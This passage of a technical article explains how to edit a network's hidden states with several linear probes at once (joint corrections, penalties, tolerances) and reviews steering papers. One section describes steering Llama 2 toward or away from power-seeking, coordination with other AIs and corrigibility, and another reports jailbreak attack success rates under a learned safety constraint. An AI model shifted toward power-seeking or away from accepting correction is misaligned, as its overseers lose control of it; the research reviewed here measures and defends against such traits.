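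In the sequential merge, the early tasks did well, with 99.59% on handwritten digits and 93.81% on satellite images, but the late ones scored only 51.14% on car models and 36.14% on scenes. This pattern matches the Gram–Schmidt shortcut and is the reverse of plain sequential correction, where the last concept comes out exact. Xia's explanation, which also fits the shortcut, is that the early changes are never filtered against the later tasks, so their interference with those tasks goes into the sum unchanged. A joint merge with 16 directions per task scored 84.25% on cars and 74.97% on scenes, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores on the late tasks.

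The parallel is limited because Xia measured classification accuracy, not distance from a target reading, and because the joint merge filters each change separately instead of solving for all the tasks together. The joint merge also failed on a language model, scoring 31.43 when merging eight copies of RoBERTa-large, while adding the weight changes at a fifth of their strength scored 59.70. Part of that gap comes from the scaling, since adding the changes at full strength scored only 39.76, but that still beat the joint merge.

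## Solving for all target values at once while holding other readings fixed

In the two-probe example, cycles of single corrections approach the state (1, −3) without reaching it. A joint correction computes this state directly by treating all the targets and held readings as one set of linear equations and finding the shortest edit that solves them.

### The shortest edit that meets every target

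As before, the rows of W are the probe directions and r lists the shortfalls. An edit δ changes the readings by Wδ, so it has to satisfy

Wδ = r

Many edits usually do this. To find the shortest, we minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to these equations, using Lagrange multipliers. Each equation gets a multiplier λ_i, and we look for the δ at which the derivative of

½‖δ‖² − λ·(Wδ − r)

is zero. The derivative with respect to δ is δ − Wᵀλ, so δ = Wᵀλ. The shortest edit is therefore a weighted sum of the probe directions, and the multipliers are the weights. Putting this back into the equations gives WWᵀλ = r, or Gλ = r. If no probe direction is a combination of the others, G has an inverse, and

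δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ r = Wᵀ G⁻¹ r

The summed correction, Wᵀr, changes the readings by Gr. The joint correction includes the inverse Gram matrix, G⁻¹, which cancels the G, so it changes the readings by exactly r.

As with a single probe, this solution is the shortest because any other edit that meets the targets includes a part perpendicular to every probe direction, which adds length without changing any reading.

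With a single probe, G is ‖w‖² and the formula reduces to the projection formula, which *Where Paths Split* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier to steer the moral reasoning of language models. With orthogonal directions of length 1, G is the identity matrix and the joint correction equals the summed one. *Generating the Unheard* (2026), a paper on reconstructing ancestral sounds, uses this case to set several traits of a state to chosen values at once. It also proves that the part of the state perpendicular to all the directions stays the same, which is also true when the directions overlap.

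The doctor can now make both corrections to the toy state h = (1, 2, 0.5). She wants to change the edema reading from 3 to −2 and the fracture reading from 1.5 to 3, so r = (−5, 1.5). The formula doesn't require probes of length 1, so she can use hers, (3, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 1), as they are. G has 25 and 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The solution is δ ≈ (−0.85, 1.06, −0.61), which changes the readings to −2 and 3.

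If she wants only to remove the edema and hold the fracture reading at 1.5, then r = (−5, 0) and δ ≈ (−0.69, 0.37, −0.73). The edit lowers the third entry, which both probes use, and raises the second, which only the fracture probe uses, to keep the fracture reading unchanged. Its length is 1.07, compared with 1 for the edema correction alone.

### How the overlap affects the length of the edit

For the probes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), starting from readings of zero, the joint correction gives these results:

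| Requested readings | Joint correction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 0.33) | 1.05 |
| 1 and −1 | (1, −3) | 3.16 |
| 1, with the other held at 0 | (1, −1.33) | 1.67 |

Correcting either concept alone takes an edit of length 1. Raising both takes an edit only slightly longer, because correcting one concept also makes most of the change needed in the other. Raising one and lowering the other takes an edit three times as long as raising both. That edit adds five times the first direction and subtracts five times the second, and these two terms mostly cancel.

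With an overlap of c, the squared lengths for the three requests are 2/(1 + c), 2/(1 − c) and 1/(1 − c²). At an overlap of 0.1, holding the other reading fixed makes the edit 0.5% longer. At 0.99, it makes the edit seven times as long, and moving the readings in opposite directions requires an edit of length 14. The edit still meets every target exactly, but the edited state may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so nearly redundant probes need separate treatment.

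### Holding a reading by removing part of a direction

A held reading needs no special handling in the formula. It is a row of W whose entry in r is zero. Gram–Schmidt, with the held directions first, leads to the same edit and shows where the extra length comes from. Take the target's direction w, remove the part that lies in the span of the held directions (the set of all their weighted sums), and move along what is left. If the rows of H are the held directions, what is left is

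p = w − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Hw

This vector, p, is perpendicular to every held direction, so moving along it changes none of the held readings. The edit Δp/‖p‖² changes the target's reading by Δ. The joint correction must be the same edit, because it also lies in the span of all the probe directions and is perpendicular to the held ones. All such vectors lie on one line, and only one of them changes the target's reading by Δ.

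In the two-probe example, p = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6. To change the first reading by 1, an edit along p must be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as long as an edit along the first probe's direction.

*OrthoEraser* (2026), a method for erasing concepts, derives the same formula for p by finding the vector closest to w that is perpendicular to all the held directions. *Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* (2022) uses the matrix I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹H to keep a network's outputs consistent with fixed equations. Multiplying any edit by this matrix removes the part that would change a held reading, so the doctor could also apply it to an edit that didn't come from a probe.

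### Adding glasses to a face without changing its age

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) made early use of this projection in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They studied generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score them for age, gender, smile, pose and glasses. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on the latent codes of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. The classifier's weight vector serves as a probe direction.

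Pose and smile were almost orthogonal to everything else, but the other three attributes overlapped: 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. The positive direction for gender is male, so making a face older along the age direction also tended to make it male. The researchers attribute this partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

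Their remedy, which they call conditional manipulation, is to subtract from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction and move along the rest. To hold several attributes, they subtract the projection onto the whole space that the held directions span. This is different from subtracting each overlap separately, and their published overlaps are enough to work out how much it matters when adding glasses:

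| Edit that raises the glasses reading by 1 | Change in age reading | Change in gender reading | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the glasses direction | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1 |
| After subtracting each overlap separately | −0.44 | −0.32 | 1.51 |
| After subtracting the joint projection | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |

The age and gender directions overlap, so subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction removes their shared part twice. The faces would then get younger and less male instead of older and more male. The joint projection avoids this by subtracting only 0.16 of the age direction and 0.44 of the gender direction.

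In the example pictures, conditional manipulation adds glasses while leaving age and gender much as they were. These pictures are the main evidence for the method, and the paper doesn't measure how much the held attributes change. Shen and colleagues choose only the direction of the edit, and the user decides how far to move, with no target reading. The distance matters because faces moved far enough from the decision boundary no longer looked like the same person.

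A more serious problem appeared in StyleGAN, a generator that first converts the latent code into a second set of numbers. In this second space, moving along the age direction added glasses to faces, even though that direction was almost orthogonal to the glasses direction. The projection was nearly zero, so subtracting it did not remove the glasses. A later version of the work, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), warns that projection has trouble separating attributes that share a subspace, but says this rarely happens when there are many dimensions. The StyleGAN case shows that even when two directions barely overlap, an edit can hold the glasses reading exactly fixed and still add glasses to the picture.

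### What it costs to compute

The joint correction adds very little computation to running a network. With k probes and a hidden state of d entries, building G takes about k²d multiplications and factoring it takes on the order of k³ more, but both steps happen only once because the probes don't change. After that, each hidden state takes kd multiplications to compute the readings, about k² to solve for the multipliers and another kd to build the edit.

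For 13 probes and 4,096 entries, that comes to about 107,000 multiplications per state. Multiplying the state by a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes 16.8 million, and a language model does this several times in every layer.

One can also compute the matrix WᵀG⁻¹ in advance. Each column is an edit that raises one reading by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-probe example the columns are (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), and the edit for any request is a combination of them.

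### Setting several traits in a language model

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also solve for several concepts together, but with steering vectors instead of probes. Each vector is a difference of class averages, rescaled to length 1. Most of their experiments use Llama 2 7B Chat and five traits: seeking power, seeking wealth, coordinating with other AIs, accepting correction (corrigibility) and preferring immediate rewards (myopia). The model answers two-choice questions. A trait's score is the average gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the trait and the one that doesn't.

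The same nominal strength can have very different effects for different vectors. For example, adding more of the power vector stops raising the score at a strength of about 0.5, and subtracting more stops lowering it at about −0.6. For each trait, the researchers therefore search for the interval around zero over which the score rises most cleanly from its lowest to its highest value, and relabel the ends of that interval −1 and 1.

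"Pushing" applies an edit of fixed strength, while "setting" moves each state along the steering vector u until u·h reaches a chosen value. In the simplest version, this value lies between the values of u·h for the two class averages. Setting uses the projection formula, with the steering vector also serving as the probe direction. For single traits, the two methods steered about equally well. Setting several traits in turn is a sequential correction, so the result depends on the order.

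To remove the dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues convert the hidden state to coordinates. Let the columns of U be the steering vectors. The part of h that lies in their span can be written in exactly one way as z1u1 + z2u2 + …, provided that none of the vectors is a combination of the others. The coordinates are

z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀh

The method sets aside the rest of h and rescales each coordinate so that the trait's two averages fall at −1 and 1. It then writes in the requested values, converts back and restores the part it set aside. Changing one coordinate adds a multiple of one steering vector and leaves the other coordinates unchanged, so the traits can be set in any order. A simple way to build this map would be to extend U to a full d × d matrix and invert it, but the computation required grows with d³. Working only within the span of the steering vectors reduces the computation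 to about that of the joint correction.

### Holding a coordinate and holding a reading

The researchers call their method orthogonalised, but holding another concept's coordinate does not hold its inner-product reading. Take u1 = (1, 0) and u2 = (0.8, 0.6) as steering vectors, and raise the first concept by 1:

| Edit | Change in u1·h and u2·h | Change in coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 |
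| (1, −1.33) | 1 and 0 | 2.78 and −2.22 |

Moving along u1 leaves the second coordinate unchanged but raises the second inner product by 0.8. The joint correction changes both coordinates so that the second inner product stays fixed.

Whether to hold the coordinates or the inner products fixed depends on what the steering vectors represent. If the network builds its hidden state by adding f1 times u1 and f2 times u2, the coordinates are the strengths f1 and f2, and adding u1 changes only the first concept. The coordinates are then the readings of the exact probes worked out earlier, (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), and applying the joint-correction formula to those probes gives multiples of the steering vectors. If u2·h is itself the best available measure of the second concept, the inner product should be held fixed. For a doctor with trained probes, the readings to hold fixed are w·h + b.

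This also means that adding an amount to one coordinate is exactly the same as adding that amount of the steering vector. The coordinate map can affect the result when setting values, because that requires computing the state's starting coordinates, but it has no effect when adding a fixed amount.

### How well setting coordinates works

Ogasawara and colleagues measure a trait's sensitivity as the standard deviation of its score as the other trait's strength varies from −2 to 2, averaged over the first trait's own strengths. They also measure its range, how far the score moves as the trait's own strength goes from −1 to 1 with the other's fixed at −1 or 1. In the table below, the sensitivity and first two range rows give averages over pairs of traits whose vectors overlap by 0.62 to 0.87. The last four rows cover six of these pairings.

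| Measure | Pushing | Setting in turn | Setting coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.508 | 0.975 if set first, 0.355 if set second | 0.827 |
| Range, other trait at −1 | 1.550 | 3.221 | 3.221 |
| Range, other trait at 1 | 1.794 | 3.040 | 3.511 |
| Range on Qwen3 8B, other trait at −1 | 0.540 | 0.468 | 0.693 |
| Range on Qwen3 8B, other trait at 1 | 0.616 | 0.300 | 0.382 |
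| Range in written answers, other trait at −1 | 1.949 | 0.086 | 2.243 |
| Range in written answers, other trait at 1 | 2.788 | 0.160 | 3.291 |

Setting all the coordinates at once cuts sensitivity by almost half compared with pushing, and the result is the same whichever trait comes first. The tiny effect of order mentioned earlier applies only to this method. Order matters much more when the traits are set one at a time. The power score's sensitivity was 0.137 when power was set after coordination and 1.492 when it was set before.

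But setting the traits in turn is less sensitive on average. Every pair has one trait set first and the other second, so the average is (0.975 + 0.355)/2 = 0.665, compared with 0.827. On this measure, the advantage of setting coordinates is that neither trait gets priority.

Much of the improvement over pushing also seems to have little to do with overlap. The wealth and myopia vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of 0.028, yet the sensitivity of the wealth score fell from 0.571 with pushing to 0.227 with setting in turn and 0.223 with setting coordinates.

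The written answers give stronger support for using coordinates. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 10. Setting the traits in turn barely changed the ratings, even though it had worked well on the two-choice questions. Setting coordinates changed the ratings slightly more than pushing did. The results on Qwen3 8B are mixed, because pushing had the larger range when the other trait was at 1.

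In another test, setting coordinates did slightly worse than setting in turn. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward less biased, less toxic and more truthful answers, all at a strength of 1. Setting in turn gave the preferred answer 72.0% of the time on bias, 96.0% on toxicity and 84.0% on truthfulness, compared with 69.5%, 95.0% and 78.5% for setting coordinates and 59.5%, 89.0% and 63.0% for the unsteered model. Pushing did worse than no steering, especially on toxicity (81.0%) and truthfulness (54.0%). Spillover between the traits may have done little harm because all three were being improved at once and none had to stay fixed. The test was meant as a comparison with MAT-Steer, which learns its steering vectors, but the unsteered scores in the two studies differ too much to compare the methods directly.

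### Warmth without sycophancy

A model used for therapy should be warm toward patients without simply agreeing with them. Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether they could lower sycophancy and raise warmth together. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Lower sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
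| Raise warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by pushing | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by "orthogonal" pushing | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Setting coordinates recovered some of the warmth lost by lowering sycophancy, but warmth stayed far below the unsteered model's level. The researchers note that almost none of their examples were both warm and free of sycophancy, and that high sycophancy and low warmth remain close together in the hidden states after orthogonalisation. The second point is an odd explanation for the lost warmth, because if high sycophancy resembled low warmth, lowering sycophancy should make the model warmer.

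The warmth vector may partly represent answer length. It came from answers written by other language models, and the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of cases.

The "orthogonal" pushing result is puzzling because warmth rose from 30.0 to 42.0, even though the paper's algebra makes pushing coordinates the same as pushing along the original steering vectors. The paper gives no separate formula for this method. The two versions may use steps of different lengths, since the method rescales each coordinate. An appendix also describes orthogonalisation as removing the projection of one vector onto the other, which would be a different edit, Shen and colleagues' conditional manipulation. Without knowing exactly what was run, we can't attribute the 12-point difference to the coordinate map.

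### Holding inner products in a language model

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) use the hidden state's inner products with the steering vectors as the readings. They add U(UᵀU)⁻¹r to the hidden state, where the columns of U are the steering vectors and r lists the requested changes in the inner products. This is the joint correction with steering vectors in place of probe directions, except that it shifts each reading by a fixed amount instead of moving it to a target reading. They point out that someone steering a single value can include extra vectors for values to protect, so that those readings are held fixed.

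The tests used questions about climate change and four values that an answer might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. The steering vector for each value was the average hidden state under a prompt that favoured it, minus the average under a neutral prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, these vectors overlapped by 0.54 to 0.87. Each test raised one value and held the other three fixed, and a second language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasised each value more.

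With plain addition, the steered answer won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the others. With the joint correction, it won 56.8% and 42.9%. Pan and colleagues define the net steering effect as the first figure minus the second, and it rose from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Plain addition holds the coordinates fixed and the joint correction holds the inner products fixed, so this also directly compares the two ways to hold a concept. Holding inner products gave the larger net effect.

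But most of the gain came from changes in the values that were supposed to stay fixed. A win rate of 50% means no change in emphasis, and plain addition already kept the other values close to that on average. The joint correction made them less prominent than in the unsteered answers, which raised the net steering effect. In a smaller test with 20 questions, the correction seems to have done better at holding the other values fixed. At a higher strength, plain addition raised their win rate to 64.8%, and the joint correction lowered it to 55.2% while raising the target's from 71.9% to 80.0%.

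The gains were smaller on larger models, at 2.4 to 4.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 to 4.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. Telling the 3B model to emphasise the target value gave a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the joint correction's 14.0. Using both gave 27.7. The correction can't supply a signal that the vectors lack. With a different type of steering vector, steering toward social justice raised the other values more than it raised social justice, even after correction.

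Pan and colleagues trained probes for the same four values as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between a value's probe direction and its steering vector was only 0.01 to 0.09, so holding u·h says little about whether the probe's reading will stay fixed. An editor who wants to move along steering vectors while meeting targets on trained probes can look for an edit of the form δ = Uα, which has to satisfy

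WUα = r

With one steering vector per probe, this system has a single solution whenever WU is invertible, but the resulting edit may be very long. At the average overlap of 0.036, changing one probe reading by moving along the matching steering vector takes an edit about 28 times as long as moving along the probe direction.

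## When targets conflict or there are too many probes

The joint correction, δ = WᵀG⁻¹r, works only if the Gram matrix G has an inverse. If one probe direction is an exact linear combination of the others, G has no inverse and some sets of targets can't be met. If a direction is only nearly a linear combination of the others, the formula still gives an edit that meets every target, but the edit may be too large to be useful.

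### Requests that no edit can meet

Suppose the doctor adds a third probe, for "any finding", whose weights are the sum of the first two probes' weights: (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.6). Any edit then changes the third reading by the sum of the changes in the other two. An edit can change the three readings by 1, −1 and 0, but not by 1, −1 and 1.

In general, an exact edit exists only if, whenever a combination of the probe directions adds up to zero, the same combination of the shortfalls does too. Here w1 + w2 − w3 = 0, so r1 + r2 − r3 must also be 0.

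In both cases, we can use the pseudoinverse G⁺ to compute the edit WᵀG⁺r. This is the shortest exact edit when one exists, and otherwise the shortest of the edits that minimize total squared error. For the impossible request, it changes the readings by 1.33, −0.67 and 0.67, so each misses its target by a third.

A hidden state with d entries has at most d independent directions, so any set of more than d probes must be dependent. Each independent reading held fixed removes one dimension in which the state can move, so holding d of them leaves the state unable to move.

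### Near-duplicate probes and the length of the edit

Trained probes are rarely exact combinations of each other, so in practice G usually has an inverse. The more common problem is the length of the edit. Since WWᵀ = G, the squared length of the joint correction is

‖δ‖² = rᵀG⁻¹WWᵀG⁻¹r = rᵀG⁻¹r

For two probes of length 1, this gives:

| Overlap | Smallest singular value of W | Length for targets 1 and 1 | Length for targets 1 and −1 |
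|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 14.1 |

The singular values of W describe how strongly the readings respond when the state moves. With an overlap of c, a step of length 1 that raises both readings together changes the list of readings by √(1 + c). A step of length 1 that pulls them apart changes it by only √(1 − c), the smallest singular value, so pulling them apart takes a longer edit. The edit's length is at most ‖r‖ divided by the smallest singular value, and the request for 1 and −1 reaches this limit. At an overlap of 0.99, that request needs an edit of length 1.41/0.10 = 14.1.

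In Yu and Diakonikolas's example, three directions nearly sum to zero, and the smallest singular value is about 0.17. Moving all three readings the same way is therefore difficult, and raising each by 1 takes an edit of length 10.

Near-duplicate probes can cause trouble even when the doctor's targets don't conflict. Suppose she has two edema probes with an overlap of 0.99, which currently read 0 and 0.5, and she wants both to read 1. Raising both readings by 0.75 would take an edit of length 0.75, but meeting both targets exactly takes one of length 3.6. Nearly all the extra length goes into making two probes for the same concept give the same reading.

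Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, identify the same weakness in transferring a set of probes from one language model to another. Their error bound divides by the smallest nonzero singular value of W. They explain that near-duplicate directions shrink this value, which increases the bound, while adding little to the space the probes cover. They therefore recommend a varied set of probes over a large one.

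Their main set has 11 probes for concepts such as toxicity, jailbreaking and sentiment. Its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is about 5.8. If the doctor used these probes for editing, the hardest request would need an edit about 5.8 times as long as the edit for the easiest request of the same size. For the two-probe example, the condition number is 3 at an overlap of 0.8 and 14 at 0.99.

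### A penalty in place of exactness

If exact targets cost too much, the doctor can accept some error in return for a shorter edit. One way is to minimise

‖Wδ − r‖² + μ‖δ‖²

where μ sets the price of moving the state. Setting the derivative to zero gives Wᵀ(Wδ − r) + μδ = 0, so the edit is again a weighted sum of probe directions, δ = Wᵀλ, with λ = (r − Wδ)/μ. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (G + μI)λ = r, and therefore

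δ = Wᵀ(G + μI)⁻¹ r

The only change from the joint correction is that μ is added to the diagonal of G. For any μ above zero the inverse exists, even with duplicate probes. With an overlap of 0.8 and μ = 0.2, the results are:

| Requested readings | Length of exact edit | Readings with the penalty | Length with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.05 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 and −1 | 3.16 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.58 |
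| 1, with the other held at 0 | 1.67 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.92 |

With the penalty, the edit achieves 90% of the requested change when the targets agree but only 50% when they are opposed. The penalty multiplies each part of the request by σ²/(σ² + μ), where σ is the singular value for that part. With μ = 0.2, this factor is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 for the agreeing targets, where σ² is 1.8, and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the opposed ones, where σ² is 0.2. The penalty thus reduces the change most where meeting the targets exactly would require the longest edit. It also limits the length of the edit to ‖r‖/(2√μ), however similar the probes are.

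With the same penalty and an overlap of 0.99, the edit achieves less than 5% of an opposed request. This is sensible if the two probes measure the same thing and differ only through noise, but it is a failure if they measure different conditions that the doctor wants to separate. The formula doesn't detect this failure, so she has to compare the new readings with the targets herself.

In the last row of the table, the held reading also drifts to 0.2. The doctor can prevent this by giving each probe its own μ and setting μ to zero for held readings. With μ = 0.2 for the target and μ = 0 for the held concept, the target reaches 0.64, the held reading stays at exactly 0, and the edit has a length of 1.07.

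### Tolerances in place of exact targets

The doctor may find it easier to state how much error she can accept than to choose a value for μ. She might want an edema reading of −2 or lower and not mind if other readings move slightly. Each demand then becomes a range:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to l_i ≤ w_i·δ ≤ u_i for every probe i

Here l_i and u_i are the smallest and largest acceptable changes in reading i. This is a quadratic program, since the aim is to minimise a squared length subject to linear inequalities.

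In the two-probe example, suppose the first reading must rise by 1 and the second may drift by up to 0.3. The shortest edit is then (1, −0.83), with length 1.30 instead of 1.67. This tolerance removes more than half of the extra length needed to hold the second reading fixed. With a tolerance of 0.8 or more, no extra length is needed, because correcting the first concept alone keeps the second reading within range.

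At the solution, each reading is either inside its range, where the limits have no effect, or at one edge. If the doctor knew which readings were at an edge, she could treat those edges as exact targets, ignore the other readings and use the joint correction. An active-set solver finds the readings at an edge by trial and error. In the example, it starts with the first target alone, which raises the second reading to 0.8. Because that is over the limit of 0.3, the solver adds 0.3 as a target and solves again. It also drops a limit if removing it would shorten the edit.

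When targets are minimums rather than exact values, correcting the readings one after another can make the edit longer than necessary. Suppose both readings must be at least 1. The first correction moves the state to (1, 0), where the second reading is 0.8, and the second correction moves it to (1.16, 0.12). Both readings are now high enough, so the procedure stops with an edit of length 1.17, while the shortest edit, (1, 0.33), has length 1.05. With exact targets, further cycles would have removed the extra length.

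Ranges can also conflict. The usual remedy is to let each reading exceed its limit at a price, which combines tolerances with a penalty.

### Dropping or merging redundant probes

If two probes are duplicates for practical purposes, the doctor can solve for fewer demands. The singular value decomposition shows which ones to give up. It writes W as a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, where moving the state along the unit vector v_k changes the readings in the pattern u_k, with strength σ_k. The edit keeps only the patterns whose singular value exceeds a threshold τ:

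δ = the sum of v_k (u_k·r)/σ_k over all k with σ_k > τ

Two probes of equal length with positive overlap have two patterns, "both up" and "one up, the other down". Dropping the second is the same as merging the probes into their average. For the two edema probes that read 0 and 0.5, the merged edit raises both readings by 0.75, to 0.75 and 1.25. The penalty reduces weak patterns gradually, while the threshold removes them completely and leaves the others exact.

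Lee and Kondor use the same kind of threshold to find the space that their probes can detect. They also compute the fraction of a new probe's direction that lies in the space spanned by an existing set, which is useful to check before adding another target. With eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harm, the fraction was 0.014 for privacy violations, 0.020 for sexually explicit content and 0.124 for harmful content overall. Even for harmful content overall, holding the other eight readings fixed would lengthen an edit by only about 7%. Probes for related concepts aren't always redundant, so the overlap is worth measuring before dropping any.

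A held probe is safer to drop than a target. If two held probes have an overlap of 0.99, dropping one lets its reading change by at most 0.14 times the length of the edit.

### One allowed range in LiSeCo

With a single probe, the quadratic program needs no search and reduces to LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso's projection onto the nearer edge of the range. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) classifies LiSeCo as state feedback, which in control engineering means a correction computed from the system's current state. It lists provable guarantees among the method's strengths.

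The guarantee covers the probe's score for each edited hidden state. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested it with narrow target ranges, from near 0 to near 1, on three models and three attributes: toxicity, sentiment and whether the text is English or Spanish. In every test, the edited states' scores fell within the target range. Each layer's edit is the smallest possible for that layer, but together the edits may not be the smallest possible for the whole network.

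The guarantee does not extend to the generated text, because the probe would have to be right about every hidden state the model can reach, and Cheng and Amo Alonso say this rarely holds in practice. Lower target scores reduced the share of toxic or negative text, but even extreme targets did not eliminate it. For switching from English to Spanish, Gemma-2-2b's average probability of producing Spanish was 0.913 on text like the probe's training data and 0.287 on computer code. Llama-3-8B did much better, at 0.987 and 0.889. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave joint constraints on several attributes to future work.

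### Many learned constraints in the safety polytope

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) imposes many constraints at once. Its safety polytope (SaP) is a region bounded by flat facets, each defined by one linear inequality. A safe example should satisfy every inequality, and an unsafe one should violate at least one. Although the method learns the facets from examples labelled only safe or unsafe, some facets came to specialise in particular harms, such as kidnapping or bullying.

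The inequalities apply to 16,384 features, which a small extra network computes from the hidden state by applying a linear map and setting negative results to zero. This makes the constraints nonlinear in the hidden state, so finding the smallest edit is no longer a quadratic program. Chen and colleagues also measure the edit by the sum of the absolute values of its entries instead of its squared length. They search for the edit with 100 gradient steps on a loss that penalises both its size and any violated inequalities. The search can stop with some inequalities still violated, so SaP doesn't guarantee that even the edited state satisfies them all.

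Its results are strong all the same. The researchers trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective attacks on each model and tested it on nine. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Without steering | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. Almost all of Qwen2's remaining failures came from one attack, which succeeded every time with or without SaP. The other eight succeeded less than 1.5% of the time.

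When the researchers removed the extra network and applied the facets as linear constraints directly on the hidden state, attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time, about as often as without steering. They also found that a more accurate detector is not necessarily a better guide for edits. They trained an ordinary neural classifier and steered with it in the same way. On Llama2 it detected unsafe states more accurately than the polytope, at 97% against 91%, but one of the strongest attacks still succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for SaP.

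Adding facets stopped helping after about 20 to 30, and many facets were rarely active in training. SaP also made Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks, which may partly explain the low attack success rate, since garbled text is unlikely to count as a harmful answer. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) reports that cones tend to work better than flat facets for kinds of harm whose hidden states point in similar directions.

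### Removing concepts with a large dictionary

The methods so far start from the few concepts that someone wants to correct or hold fixed, whereas PaCE (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from as many concepts as possible. It represents the hidden state as a combination of concept directions, removes the unwanted ones and keeps the rest.

Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "apple" as (0.8, 0.6), and a state contains both at strength 1, so h = (1.8, 0.6). Removing "red" by orthogonal projection gives (0, 0.6), which equals "apple" minus 0.8 times "red". This removes too much because part of "apple" lies along the "red" direction. Subtracting "red" at its actual strength of 1 instead leaves (0.8, 0.6), which is "apple". This is an oblique projection, equivalent to setting one of Ogasawara and colleagues' coordinates to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

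With only these two directions, the mixture is unique. PaCE has 40,000 directions, one for each of the most frequent words in a standard collection of English texts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 sentences for each word, and PaCE extracted a direction from the hidden states for those sentences. So many directions in a few thousand dimensions must be linearly dependent, so every state has infinitely many possible mixtures.

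PaCE picks one by minimising

½‖h − Dc‖² + α(τ‖c‖₁ + ½(1 − τ)‖c‖²)

The columns of D are the concept directions, and c lists their strengths. The term ‖c‖₁, the sum of the absolute strengths, pushes most of them to exactly zero. The squared term plays the same role as μ in the penalised correction and makes the answer unique, provided τ is below 1. GPT-4 decides in advance which concepts are undesirable for a task. The method sets their strengths to zero, rebuilds the state and adds back h − Dc, the part of h that the dictionary did not capture, because it may contain useful information such as grammar.

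A sparse mixture can be the wrong one. If the dictionary also contained a length-1 direction for "red apple", halfway between the other two, a strength of 1.9 in that direction would reproduce the state. The sum of absolute strengths would be 1.9 instead of 2, so the first penalty would be lower, but there would be no separate "red" to remove. The squared term is smaller for the two separate directions, so the outcome depends on τ. The penalties also shrink the estimated strengths, so some of an unwanted concept can remain in the unexplained part. PaCE doesn't set a target for any probe or guarantee what a probe will read after the edit.

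In tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, LLaMA2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 50.2% with a small dictionary of emotions and hand-picked concepts to remove. Decomposing the state over 10,000 concepts raised the score to 57.6%. Also clustering the concepts, letting GPT-4 choose which to remove, and removing the top 50 raised it to 76.5%. PaCE lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 43.4% to 37.1%, while orthogonal projection lowered it to 34.1% and vector subtraction to 29.0%. On the larger LLaMA2-13B-Chat, PaCE lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

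Those two rival methods removed only one concept, "harmful", while PaCE removed 50. Luo and colleagues argue that applying the simpler methods to so many concepts would push the state too far from the original. That is a fair objection to adding up 50 separate corrections, but a joint projection would count shared parts only once. Without a comparison to joint projection, it is unclear how much of PaCE's advantage comes from the oblique projection.

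The dictionary also makes each edit slow. Responses took 44.8 seconds on average, compared with 12.4 without intervention. A greedy solver limited to 50 concepts cut the time per decomposition from 0.41 to 0.05 seconds, but the safety score fell from 72.0% to 63.1%.

### Protecting stored states instead of readings

AlphaSteer, by Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), protects everything about a chosen set of states by keeping their edits close to zero, whereas a held reading protects one concept in every state that the doctor edits.

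Its purpose is to make a language model refuse malicious prompts without refusing harmless ones. It replaces the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the state, adding a multiple of Δh, where Δ is a d × d matrix. Let the columns of H_b be stored hidden states from benign prompts and those of H_m states from malicious ones. The matrix should satisfy

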